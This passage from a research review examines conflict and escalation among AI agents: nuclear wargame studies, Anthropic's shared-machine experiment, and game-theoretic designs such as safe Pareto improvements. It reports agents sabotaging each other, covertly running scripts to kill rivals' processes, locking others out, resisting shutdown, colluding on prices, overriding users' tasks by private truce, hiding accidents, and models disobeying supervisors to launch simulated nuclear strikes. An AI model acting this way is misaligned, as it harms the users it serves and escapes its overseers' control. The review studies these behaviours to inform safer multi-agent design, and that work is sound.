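In all 21 games, no model chose any of the eight concessions, even a symbolic one. The mildest action any model took was to return forces to their starting positions, which happened 45 times. A player trying to win had little reason to concede, because the rules gave territory to the more aggressive side and players were warned in several scenarios that backing down would be disastrous.

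Deadlines also seem to have mattered. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of six open-ended games and in all eight games with a deadline. But the deadline games also had different stories. One story included an enemy plan to overthrow the government and the statement that "all options must be considered", which could encourage escalation with or without a time limit.

### Wars without a provocation

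*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) uses a much simpler game. In each round, two agents choose at the same time whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. The outcomes rank as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with attacking in place of defecting.

GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini each played 20 games against a copy of itself in each of four versions. The last column is calculated from Chupilkin's counts of attackers:

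| Version | Games ending in war | Agents that attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown number of rounds | 65% | 49% |
| Three agents | 81.3% | 62% |
| Two agents that can exchange messages | 42.5% | 26% |
| Two agents told there are exactly 10 rounds | 100% | 83% |

Adding a third agent makes war more likely even if no agent becomes more aggressive, because one attacker is enough to start a war. But the share of agents that attacked also rose, from about half to 62%. When agents knew which round was the last, they often reasoned that they would attack in round 10, so they had no reason to hold back in round 9, and so on back to the start.

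Almost all of these wars began without an earlier clash. In the first version, 51 of the 52 wars began in round 1, before either agent had done anything to the other. GPT-5's stated reason for attacking was that it at least ruled out the worst outcome, being attacked while doing nothing. Any attack ended the game, so agents could not retaliate, forgive or explain a mistake.

The effect of messages is puzzling for a similar reason. The number of games with a war in round 1 fell from 51 to 33 when agents could send messages, but they couldn't read each other's messages until the next round, so nothing they read can explain the drop. The agents may have been more willing to wait because they expected to talk later, or because the instructions about messages made the game seem more cooperative.

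Messages were not binding here either. One copy of GPT-5 proposed that anyone planning to attack should announce it a round in advance, but nothing enforced the rule. A device that made both agents follow the rule would have removed the danger of a surprise attack, which was GPT-5's reason for attacking first. Commitment devices could therefore probably have prevented many wars in this game.

### What changed after the first wargames

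The best-known early experiment is in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). Eight copies of one model each ran a country for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from disarmament to a nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated at the start, even when the scenario contained no initial conflict.

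Nuclear attacks were rare. In the scenario without an initial conflict, they made up about 0.2% of actions for GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none. Nuclear attacks made up about 7% of the actions of a version of GPT-4 without safety training. Escalation scores were higher at the end than at the beginning in every condition, but most increases were not statistically significant.

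According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, some of which disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes. For *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. The models accepted more harm to civilians as a crisis went on, and the average score for simulated casualties rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones.

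However, instructions can greatly reduce escalation. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment with Mistral-7B, a small open model. They added fewer than 50 words asking the model to think about de-escalation before it acted, and the average escalation score fell by 57%. Making the model's output less random cut the score by 48%. They ran only ten simulations per condition, but the effect of the added instruction fits Sajja and colleagues' finding that a simple instruction can restrain an unbound agent.

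Later work also showed that the answers are unstable. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models prompts based on 151 expert-written scenarios and repeated each prompt five times, for about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use between 8% and 23% of the time, but a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of those prompts. Payne mostly ran each pairing once per scenario, so a rerun could easily turn out differently.

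Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. The language of the prompt may also affect the results. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that Payne ran every simulation in English. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary of the paper's own tests, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese. Similarly, in the earlier audits, a prompt's layout changed how often models cooperated.

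### Training data or the rules of the game?

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, simulated a border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. They expected their AI players to escalate and were surprised when they didn't. The players set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. They carried out some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without any demonstrations. Finally, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

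They suggest that escalation may come from the objectives a game sets and not from the models. This was partly a response to Panda and Reddie (2026), who blame the training data in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. Panda and Reddie argue that books on nuclear strategy are full of threats and resolve, while far less has been written about how to end a nuclear crisis or accept a defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and discuss their doubts in private. A model learns mostly from the public statements. Rivera and colleagues raised a similar explanation in 2024 but said it still needed testing.

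League and Dawson contrast their results with Payne's, which they cite as finding tactical nuclear use in 95% of simulations. Payne reports that figure as the share of games in which at least one side reached that level (20 of 21). About three quarters of sides reached it when each side of each game is counted separately. Payne's breakdown by model gives 86% for Claude, 79% for Gemini and 64% for GPT-5.2.

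Even these figures may overstate how often the models chose to use nuclear weapons. Payne counts every action scored at 450 or more as tactical use, including two higher-scoring actions that are only threats or warnings. The breakdown also counts the results of accidents, since it lists GPT-5.2 as reaching full nuclear war in 14% of its games although the model never chose to. Nuclear use was clearly common in Payne's games, but the 95% figure doesn't measure how often a model chose it.

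League and Dawson ran each version of their game only a few times, and they acknowledge that they can't tell which difference from Payne's design mattered. Players without set goals may have less to fight over, or a list of 30 actions, many of them nuclear, may suggest moves that a player would not have thought of. Rivera and colleagues gave countries both conflicting goals and a list of actions.

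The two explanations are compatible, but neither seems sufficient alone. An objective could give a model a reason to escalate, and its training data could supply the methods. In Payne's alliance scenario, one pair of models escalated to a threat against major cities, while another pair under the same rules went only as far as nuclear signalling, so the choice of models must matter. But Red's behaviour changed with its instructions, so a fixed disposition can't fully explain the escalation.

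League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs of one fixed model in one scenario, with and without set goals and with and without a list of moves. These runs would be inexpensive and would separate the effects of the two design differences. They wouldn't test Panda and Reddie's explanation, though, because the model's training would be the same in every run. To test it, researchers could train copies of a model on additional writing about de-escalation and see whether they behave differently in the same game.

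### From simulated crises to deployed agents

Panda and Reddie consider it a "category error" to treat games between models as evidence about human crises, because wargames exist to study human judgment. League and Dawson reply that AI decision-makers are worth studying too, since people and AI systems may make future decisions together. Panda and Reddie's objection carries less weight for agents that act on a principal's behalf, because the model's behaviour is what matters in that case.

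These games are still far removed from a real nuclear decision. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that people won't hand such decisions to language models, partly because an enemy could manipulate the data the models receive. Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control. They count Russia among the seven, though Schwartz and Horowitz did not credit it with such a commitment. A model could still influence a decision by writing the options that a leader chooses from.

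Models may also behave differently in famous situations than in new ones. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model in a simulated Cold War crisis might likewise be reproducing accounts of the Cold War from its training data. A dispute over a misdated payment has no such famous precedent, so we can't use a high rate of nuclear threats in Payne's games to estimate how often models would cancel orders.

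Commercial agents also differ from Payne's players in ways that could make escalation less likely. A firm doesn't automatically gain by taking the harsher action, and the two sides can usually exchange messages before responding. But deployed agents nearly always have an objective, such as getting the best price or recovering a debt. League and Dawson's peaceful games, in which the players chose their own goals, may therefore be a poor guide to how deployed agents behave.

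Outside crisis simulations, these results are most easily used as a reason to test for particular behaviours. None of Payne's models admitted an accident, so a retailer might want to know whether its purchasing agent would tell a supplier about an order it had cancelled by mistake. The retailer could stage such a mistake in a test system and check the agent's next message, but a few trials wouldn't be enough. An agent that hides one mistake in ten has a 35% chance of passing ten tests and about a 4% chance of passing 30.

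## What happens when AI agents get in each other's way on shared systems?

When AI agents disrupt each other's work on a shared system, they often mistake the disruption for an attack and retaliate. In the best-known experiment, every model committed sabotage, though the most capable one nearly always agreed to a truce eventually. Nobody had given these agents commitment devices, but some wrote scripts that attacked their rivals automatically, and such scripts have much in common with commitments.

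### Three agents and one program

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents were given conflicting tasks on a shared system. In each episode, three copies of the same Claude model had their own virtual machines and shared a fourth, which held an application's Python backend. The researchers told one copy to move the backend to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript, without telling any of them about the others. They observed each episode for four hours and ran 120 episodes for each model.

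A typical conflict went like this:

1. An agent noticed that something was interfering with its work.
2. It decided that somebody was doing this on purpose.
3. It protected its own work and sabotaged the others'.
4. It wrote a script that kept finding rivals' programs and shutting them down, with no further decisions from the agent.

The agents were right that somebody was undoing their work but wrong about why, since the others were only following their own instructions. Payne's simulated leaders similarly mistook accidents for deliberate moves.

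People who ask for a program in Rust or Go presumably don't want sabotage, so outside a laboratory this conflict would count as unintended, even though the agents chose to escalate. One copy of Mythos Preview considered going further and locking the others out to end the fighting. It reasoned that this would be very aggressive and might harm real colleagues, but the alternative seemed to be an endless fight that would make the system unusable.

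### Do the scripts count as commitment devices?

A script that stops a rival's program whenever it finds one running works much like a conditional commitment. If it checks every ten seconds, it makes 1,440 checks in four hours without further input from the agent that wrote it, so it would shut down a rival's program even if that rival had just decided to make peace.

Even so, the scripts don't fit the definition of a commitment device. The agents didn't announce them, and some tried to hide them, but a threat can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it. The agent that wrote a script could also normally delete it, and in many truces the agents did.

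The scripts also had a different purpose from a threat of retaliation, and were closer to a continuing attack. A threat works best if nobody has to carry it out, but these scripts helped their owners only by running, because they cleared the way for their owners' versions of the program.

But a script can become irrevocable by accident. Suppose A starts one and B then locks A out of the shared machine. A can no longer delete the script, which may keep attacking B's programs even if A wants to stop. Some of the agents' code also copied itself, so deleting one copy might not have stopped it. Such a script is as hard to stop as a strong commitment but doesn't deter anyone.

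Anthropic doesn't report how often that happened, or whether the scripts made the conflicts longer. To test the scripts' effect, the researchers could repeat the experiment with agents that can still sabotage each other but can't leave anything running. If those conflicts ended sooner, automation would be part of the problem even though no agent was bound.

### How the conflicts ended

The researchers sorted the outcomes into four kinds. In a settlement by force, one agent locked the others out. In a settlement by passivity, all but one agent refused to continue. A truce required all three agents to agree. The remaining conflicts never settled.

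Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs (about 118 of 120). Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and each model left dozens of conflicts unresolved after four hours. Most conflicts between copies of Opus 4.8 or the Mythos models ended within two hours. Anthropic says the older models did worse because they repeatedly failed to consider what the other agents were trying to do.

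The agents made many of these truces by leaving notes in the shared project. They apologized, removed their harmful code, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a human to step in. One copy of Opus 4.8 wrote, "My peers have behaved with integrity," and admitted that it had not. This is a welcome contrast with Payne's simulated crises, where no model told its opponent about an accident.

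The 98% figure describes only how the conflicts ended, though, and some of the runs it counts involved a lot of force. In some Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 runs, one agent won by locking the others out, then reversed this and agreed to a truce. A company whose service went down during such a conflict would probably still care about the outage. Anthropic warns that models that are better at carrying out tasks aren't necessarily better at coordinating, and may resort to force faster.

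### The tournament

In several runs, copies of Mythos 5 settled the dispute with a contest. They compared how well the program performed in each language, and the winner took over the project. In Anthropic's example, the Rust agent won, and the other two gave up the tasks their users had given them.

The Rust agent proposed an objective test while expecting Rust to win, and called the idea "self-serving but genuinely principled". It looked for measures that the others would accept as neutral but that would probably favour Rust, and reminded itself not to appear to be picking metrics that suited it.

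Anthropic calls the arrangement a "self-negotiated commitment device". It was a conditional commitment, since each agent agreed to stand down if it lost. But Anthropic describes nothing that would have stopped a loser from resuming its work, so the commitment may have rested on little more than the agents' promises and the prospect of another fight. Still, the tournament ended a conflict with an announced commitment and no obvious enforcement. The scripts, which enforced without any announcement, did not.

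Even a biased contest can be better than continued fighting. Suppose each user values a program in their own language at 10, a working program in another language at 4, and one that the agents keep breaking at 0. A fair contest between three equal entries would be worth 6 to each user on average. If Rust has a 90% chance of winning and the others have 5% each, the contest is worth 9.4 to the Rust user and 4.3 to each of the others.

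No outcome could have given all three users what they asked for, but they might have preferred to choose the language themselves, or at least the test for choosing it. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a blog post about the experiment, objects that the agents' private agreement overrode the requirements of two of the three users. The truces in which agents asked for human help left that decision to people but caused some delay.

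Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation considers it an important open question how readily agents will drop their own task for one that a group gives them. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson points out that developers want agents that avoid needless conflict but don't secretly collude. This is difficult because the same skill that helps agents resolve a conflict over a program can also help them fix prices. In Anthropic's other experiments, several agents that sold the same product and could message each other privately had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round.

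### Was the conflict built into the test?

*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* also argues that the experiment can't show how common such conflicts are, because the researchers assigned incompatible tasks and gave every agent full control of the shared machine, two conditions that will probably rarely coincide in normal use. It adds that Anthropic tested only Claude models and released no formal paper or code. Anthropic said that behaviour it had seen in real-world deployment inspired the test, but the post criticises the company for giving no specific case.

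Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had described a similar case two months earlier. The company had set copies of Mythos 5 to work on maths problems, but faulty software sometimes started several of them in the same folder, where they had to share files, tools and a limit on requests. Many of the agents shut down others and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. Some wrongly concluded that words in their reasoning were causing a safety filter to stop them. This case may have inspired the August experiment, though Anthropic doesn't say so.

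A software fault, not incompatible tasks, set these agents against each other, so this is a real example of an incident that grew into a conflict nobody wanted. Anthropic calls such conflicts very rare and found only this one in the internal use it monitored. But they may be rare because its agents seldom shared a workspace by accident. A single case can't show how often agents that do share a system come into conflict, which a firm needs to know if it plans to put many agents on one system.

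*ClashBench* (2026) tested a simpler problem, in which an agent finds another process already using a resource. Under the default conditions, agents explicitly recognized the conflict in 64.7% of runs. In 65.6% of the runs where they reported it, they interfered with the other process before the user had decided what to do. They stopped to wait for a decision in only 19.4% of those runs. Some described the disruption as routine or reversible. Whoever was running the other process could easily see the interference as an attack, even though the agents hadn't necessarily mistaken anything for one themselves.

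The researchers built that conflict in too, but similar situations are becoming more common. *Worse Together* (2026) gives the examples of researchers sharing a computing budget and developers contributing to one project, each with their own agent. In its four test environments, separate agents often served their users worse than a single coordinator did. Some of the causes involved no sabotage, such as agents that gradually stopped participating, left work unfinished or never received a request.

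Agents can also ruin a shared system without any hostility. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests, or about one in 20,500. The agents needed a way to take turns, and a truce wouldn't have helped because none of them was retaliating.

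For a different project, an engineer at Anthropic had each parallel agent claim a task by writing a small file. If another agent tried to claim the same task, the software made it choose a different one. This prevented duplicate work, but it might not have stopped the fight over the Python program. Those three agents had different tasks, so each could have held a valid claim while undoing the others' work.

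### When agents have to bargain

Coding agents behaved much better in an experiment where they had to negotiate for a shared machine. In *SCARCE*, Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026) gave each agent its own programs to rebuild, its own deadline and a budget of credits. The agents could run code only on the shared machine, one at a time. In each round of negotiation, they asked for a place in the queue and bid credits for it. They could also exchange private messages before voting on the order.

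Kumar and colleagues studied eight models and more than 1,500 records of their behaviour. The agents soon made informal agreements that carried over from one task to the next. Some gave up a better place in the queue to keep an earlier promise, and one wrote that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment". These agreements appeared mainly with recent frontier models, and only when agents could remember earlier tasks. Reputation and the hope of future favours seem to have largely taken the place of the binding contracts used in other experiments.

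The agreements weren't always good for everyone. Some agents formed coalitions and gave a partner the next slot even when another agent had an equally strong claim. Such a coalition could also draw its members into a partner's dispute, as a mutual-defence pledge does.

But software controlled access to the machine, so an agent couldn't simply seize it or lock out a rival. This restriction may explain the lack of open fighting at least as well as the chance to negotiate does. Anthropic could help separate the two explanations by giving its three agents a message board and leaving everything else unchanged.

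### Retaliation in simulated towns

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) studied agents that could both negotiate with and harm each other. They ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth used a mixture of all four. The agents could talk, trade and vote on laws. They could also punch each other, steal and set fire to buildings, although the rules prohibited it. Other researchers have tested rule enforcement in a similar town.

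In the town that ran on Grok 4.1 Fast, fighting began within hours. An agent called Blackbox punched another, Anchor, who hit back within the same minute. About an hour later, a third agent, Flora, threatened Anchor and then stole from it. Anchor told Flora to return double what it had stolen or face a town-wide bounty. By the end of the first day, five agents had broken the rules, and agents kept retaliating against each other for the rest of the run.

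Anchor's demand was a conditional threat with a penalty larger than the original harm. But nothing bound Anchor to carry it out, so the episode is evidence of an inclination to retaliate. The prompts probably encouraged that inclination, since they instructed Anchor to "manufacture productive conflict" and Blackbox to take what it could. The agents in the Claude Sonnet 4.6 town had the same roles and committed no violence, theft or arson, so the choice of model also mattered.

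All ten Grok agents died within the first week, but the fighting may not have been the main cause. In this simulation, agents die if they run out of energy or if the others vote to remove them. Theft could contribute by leaving an agent unable to pay for energy. But the GPT-5-mini town also died out, despite very little violence.

Kade, an agent running on Claude, broke no rules in 1,826 actions in the all-Claude town. In the mixed town, an agent running on Gemini burned down Kade's home and burned the shared library twice. Kade then threatened the Gemini agent once and stole from it twice. These were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions.

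Akkil and colleagues describe this as "normative drift", in which an agent's behaviour depends partly on the norms of those around it. A simpler explanation is that nobody in the all-Claude town had burned down Kade's home. Kade may have been equally inclined to retaliate in both towns but had a reason to do so in only one. Kade's reply was also milder than the arson, so the exchange could have ended if the arsonist had responded in proportion.

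Living in a mixed town seems to have made other agents break fewer rules. Agents running on Grok broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own town but only 0.4% in the mixed one. A firm that tests its agent only against copies of itself could therefore overestimate or underestimate how well it will behave around agents running on other models.

The published figures come from one run of each town. Akkil and colleagues ran each setup several times and found the same general pattern, but the exact numbers varied. Kade's three violations are especially weak evidence that it behaved differently in the two towns. If Kade had broken the rules at the same average rate in both, with each action independent, it would have had a 26% chance of a clean record in the all-Claude town. The other nine agents there also had clean records, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

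## Which designs keep a commitment from turning an incident into a conflict?

Some designs make a commitment less likely to be triggered by mistake, and others reduce the damage when it is. The simpler ones, such as a second check on the trigger or a cap on retaliation, require little of the agents but usually weaken the threat. Safe Pareto improvements, which change how agents bargain so that no principal ends up worse off, are meant to remove much of the damage without weakening anyone's position. They require far more of the agents, and the support for them comes mostly from theorems.

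### Limits on the commitment itself

Each of these limits interrupts an escalation cascade at a different point:

| Limit | What it interrupts | What it costs in credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Verified trigger | A response to a false observation | Some real attacks go unproven |
| Delay before acting | A response to an error that somebody would soon have found | An attacker may use the time to get out of reach |
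| Proportionate cap | Growth from one reply to the next | Very profitable attacks still pay |
| Expiry date | Clashes between old rules that nobody has reviewed | An attacker can wait for the date |
| Right to renegotiate | Damage after two commitments clash | The other side may push harder, expecting a new deal |
| Pause from outside | Fast exchanges among many agents | An attacker can strike just before a pause |

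In the purchasing case, the supplier could have committed to act only if its own log and the bank's record both showed a late payment. If each source wrongly shows one payment in 1,000 as late, and their errors are independent, both are wrong about one time in a million. A supplier with 2,000 payments a year would then have a false trigger about once in 500 years, compared with twice a year using one source. If each source also misses 5% of the payments that really are late, the rule catches about 90% of them, which is probably enough to deter most customers from paying late. But the second source doesn't help if both take the date from the same faulty clock.

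A delay helps only if somebody finds the error in time. If people find half of the remaining errors every six hours, waiting 24 hours prevents 15 in 16 mistaken responses. Unlike a grace period, the delay doesn't make late payment free, and a smart contract can hold the customer's deposit during the wait.

If each side caps its reply at half the harm it suffered, the total harm can't exceed twice that of the original incident. If both overestimate the harm by 10%, the limit rises to about 2.2 times. The cap also weakens deterrence. If an attacker gains 10 by doing 12 in harm, the reply can do only 6 in harm, so the attacker still benefits. Generous tit-for-tat also gives up some deterrence to limit escalation, by skipping some retaliations at random.

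An expiry date on commitments can expose a conflict between two rules that have coexisted for years without trouble, but only if someone reviews the rules before renewing them. It does not stop a false alarm from triggering a commitment that is still in force.

A right to renegotiate is harder to design. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, considers two systems that each demand 60% of a resource. Each could promise to back down if their demands clash, but either might refuse to make this promise because the other could exploit it by demanding more. Requiring both sides to agree before either is released from a commitment avoids this problem. However, both may want to cancel the retaliation even after a deliberate attack, and that possibility weakens deterrence.

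An outside party can impose a pause without the agents' consent, as the exchange did during the 2010 flash crash. As with a human override, though, a pause helps only if somebody can use the time to find out what went wrong, and both sides have to trust whoever controls it.

### Settling as if they had fought

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, leave the demands alone and try to remove the damage. In their example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each country leaves the decision to a representative, who can demand the desert or refrain, and can send an army or only the country's leader. Aliceland's payoff comes first:

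| | B demands, army | B refrains, army | B demands, leader | B refrains, leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A demands, army** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **A refrains, army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **A demands, leader** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **A refrains, leader** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so both raise armies, and war follows if both demand the desert. The countries could agree on a compromise in advance, but if they can't predict what their representatives would do, they can't tell whether the compromise is better. The safe Pareto improvement works without a prediction:

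1. Both countries tell their representatives to send only leaders.
2. They also tell them to treat a clash between the leaders as if it were worth −3 to each country, like a war.
3. The representatives now face the same numbers as in the game with armies, so they should make the same choices.
4. If they would have gone to war, both leaders demand the desert and each country really gets 1. Every other outcome pays what it would have paid with armies.

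The pretence in step 2 is essential. If the representatives valued a clash at its real worth of 1, both would always demand the desert. A country that would have won the desert outright with armies, for a payoff of 2, would then be worse off, getting only 1.

In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each representative demands the desert one time in four, so war breaks out one time in 16. The change raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. It helps whenever the real chance of war is above zero.

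Each country's instruction has to be conditional on the other country giving the matching instruction. Otherwise, Aliceland could send its army against an unarmed neighbour and get a payoff of 5. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such paired instructions can form a program equilibrium.

The argument also needs two assumptions about the representatives. They must ignore any option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and they must play games with the same structure in the same way, even if the labels differ or a player's payoffs are multiplied by a positive number. Language models may well violate the second assumption, though it seems mild for a careful strategist, because rescaling the payoffs or reformatting the prompt has changed how often they cooperate.

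A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats against a single agent. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post. Suppose a supplier could threaten to let 50,000 euros' worth of a retailer's goods spoil. The retailer gives its agent the extra goal of preventing the deletion of a worthless digital token, and gives that goal slightly more weight than protecting the goods.

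The supplier now does slightly better by threatening the token, because the agent is a little more likely to give in. If the agent refuses, or a false alarm sets off the threat, the retailer loses a token and keeps its goods. The agent still concedes about as often as before, so the supplier loses almost nothing. But the supplier has to believe that the agent really cares about the token, which may be hard to prove.

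### Programs that renegotiate

Two sides could also hold a lottery instead of a war, with each side as likely to win the territory as it would have been in battle. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) examines when self-interested agents would choose such arrangements. In its example, two AI assistants have to agree on a meeting time for their principals. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants insist on different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0.

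A renegotiation program adds a second stage to whatever program the agent would have used anyway:

1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it follows the original program.
2. It works out what the two original programs would do together.
3. If that result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise they keep the original result.

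Two assistants that insist on different slots could both propose slot 3 instead, but they might propose different improvements and fail to agree again. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program name a set of acceptable results, which can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, the programs choose a result from the overlap that they can't improve for one principal without hurting the other.

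Under the paper's conditions, each principal gets at least its Pareto meet minimum, the lowest payoff it receives in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Slots 1 and 2 are both efficient, and each principal gets 1 in the slot that is worse for it, so both get at least 1.

In Chicken, the three outcomes without a crash are efficient, and the worst of them for either driver is −1. Two drivers who would have crashed for −10 each could therefore draw lots, so that both swerve nine times in ten and they crash one time in ten. Each then averages −1, the same as a driver who gives way to the other. They would do better if both always swerved, but the theorem doesn't guarantee they will agree to that.

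The guarantee stops at the rival's Pareto meet minimum because a more generous offer could reward the rival for causing a clash. A rival that gets only this minimum after a clash does no better than if it had given in completely.

Renegotiation could have helped the purchasing agents even if nobody had found the time-zone error. Contrite tit-for-tat and pledges against unprovoked attacks work only if the agents agree on who was at fault. Two renegotiation programs would need only the information that stopping deliveries and cancelling every order would hurt both firms.

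The conditions are demanding, however. The agents have to read each other's programs exactly, submit them at the same time and know each other's payoffs. Each principal also has to believe that its rival won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate, or withdraw other offers once it accepts the minimum. And if renegotiating wouldn't change a principal's expected payoff, the principal has to choose it anyway.

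### Promises that others can check afterwards

It is hard to prove that a representative has new goals, especially if the representative is a person or a committee. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) therefore look for promises that others can check by watching what happens.

In one example, two countries dispute a seaway that melting ice has opened. Each can claim it by announcement or by sending its navy. Before acting, each country writes "announce" or "navy" on a piece of paper and they reveal the papers together. They have already promised what they will do for each pair of answers:

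| Answers | Payoffs without the promise | Payoffs with the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Both write "announce" | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| One writes "navy", the other "announce" | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both write "navy" | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Every new payoff is 0.6 times the old one, plus 2, so the incentives stay the same and the countries should give the answers they would have acted on anyway. Sauerberg and Oesterheld print −5.5, but their formula gives −4. The countries can produce that payoff by tossing a coin between war and joint control. In the other two rows, the gains come from drawing lots over which country claims the whole seaway, a claim neither would normally make alone.

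A public coin toss lets anyone check whether the countries kept their promise, and a court or the fear of a bad reputation could enforce it. But the countries would still fight half of the wars they would have fought without the promise. They could avoid more of the damage if each could prove in advance what it would otherwise have done. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that players who can prove this can find a safe improvement whenever they might otherwise reach a result that could be better for someone without being worse for anyone.

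### How often does an improvement exist?

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (November 2026), Sauerberg and Oesterheld searched for safe improvements in 350,000 random two-player games, with 50,000 games of each size from three to nine actions per player and payoffs between 0 and 1. A "token game" is a round of written answers like the one in the seaway dispute.

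| Method | Games with a safe improvement |
|---|---|
| Changing the representatives' goals | 6.4% |
| Agreeing on one fixed outcome | 7.5% |
| Token game | 9.0% |
| Token game in which players can destroy some of their own payoff | 10.6% |
| Token game with payments between players | 46.3% |

Payments make a large difference, but in 33% of all games they allow only one player to gain, while both could gain in about 13%. The improvement counts as safe when only one player gains, because nobody loses, but a player with nothing to gain has little reason to sign. Random payoffs also don't resemble those of a trade dispute or a war, so these percentages are better for comparing methods than for predicting how many real conflicts the methods could soften.

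The same paper describes a way to avoid a crash while keeping the threat at full strength. Suppose two drivers get 3 each if both swerve, 5 and 1 if only one does, and −9 each if they crash. Before choosing, they sell an outsider a claim that pays 24 if both choose to go straight. If both do, they swerve instead, which gives them 6 in total, and pay the outsider 24. Each still ends up with −9, as in a crash, so the drivers have no new reason to take risks. In the mixed equilibrium, each chooses to go straight one time in six, so both do one time in 36. The claim is therefore worth about 0.67, and the drivers split the price.

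An accidental clash would still leave each driver as badly off as a real crash would, although the money they lose would go to the outsider. The outsider would therefore profit from causing a clash, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld have to assume that it can't influence the game.

### Would agents agree to an improvement?

The two sides may want different improvements. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine adding an option to the desert game that lets Aliceland annex the desert peacefully after a clash. If Aliceland insists on that version and Bobbesia on the original one, they may face the same risk of war as before. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that a country can accept any improvement the other proposes, provided no further safe improvement is possible, because in disputes like this every such version removes the war.

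How much a country gives up by accepting the other's favourite improvement depends on the method. In the random games where the players preferred different improvements, a player who did this got on average 46% of its own greatest possible gain when the method was to change the representatives' goals, but only 9% with token games and payments.

Agents may also demand more because conflict has become less damaging. The two drivers who could secretly lock their wheels each locked one time in ten and lost 0.1 on average. Suppose a guarantee cuts each driver's loss in a crash from 10 to 1. Locking is then no worse than swerving if the other driver is locked, and it wins if the other driver is free. Both drivers therefore always lock and lose 1 each, ten times as much as before. If they had kept locking only one time in ten, they would have lost just 0.01 on average.

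The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda, which Anthony DiGiovanni published in April 2026, discusses two safeguards against agents demanding more because an improvement is available. "Participation independence" requires an agent to make the same demands as it would if the other side had refused the improvement. "Foreknowledge independence" is stricter because the demands must also match what the agent would have chosen if it had known about the refusal beforehand. An agent that demands 60% from everyone satisfies the first condition but violates the second if it would have asked for only 50% without the prospect of an improvement. Researchers haven't settled which condition is necessary. The agenda also says that DiGiovanni and colleagues' program needs reworking because it offers its fallback even to agents that bargain harder.

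Early decisions could rule out these designs. In the agenda's example, developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then wiped out humanity, nobody could approve a surrogate goal. A less extreme example would be a firm that gives its purchasing agent an irrevocable bargaining rule with no provision for renegotiation. The agenda recommends adding exceptions that take little effort and keep these designs available. Its author expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but doesn't consider this certain enough to rely on.

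The order of decisions matters too. An agent has more reason to keep its demands low if it adopts a surrogate goal before setting them, because it will already care about the thing that rivals threaten in response.

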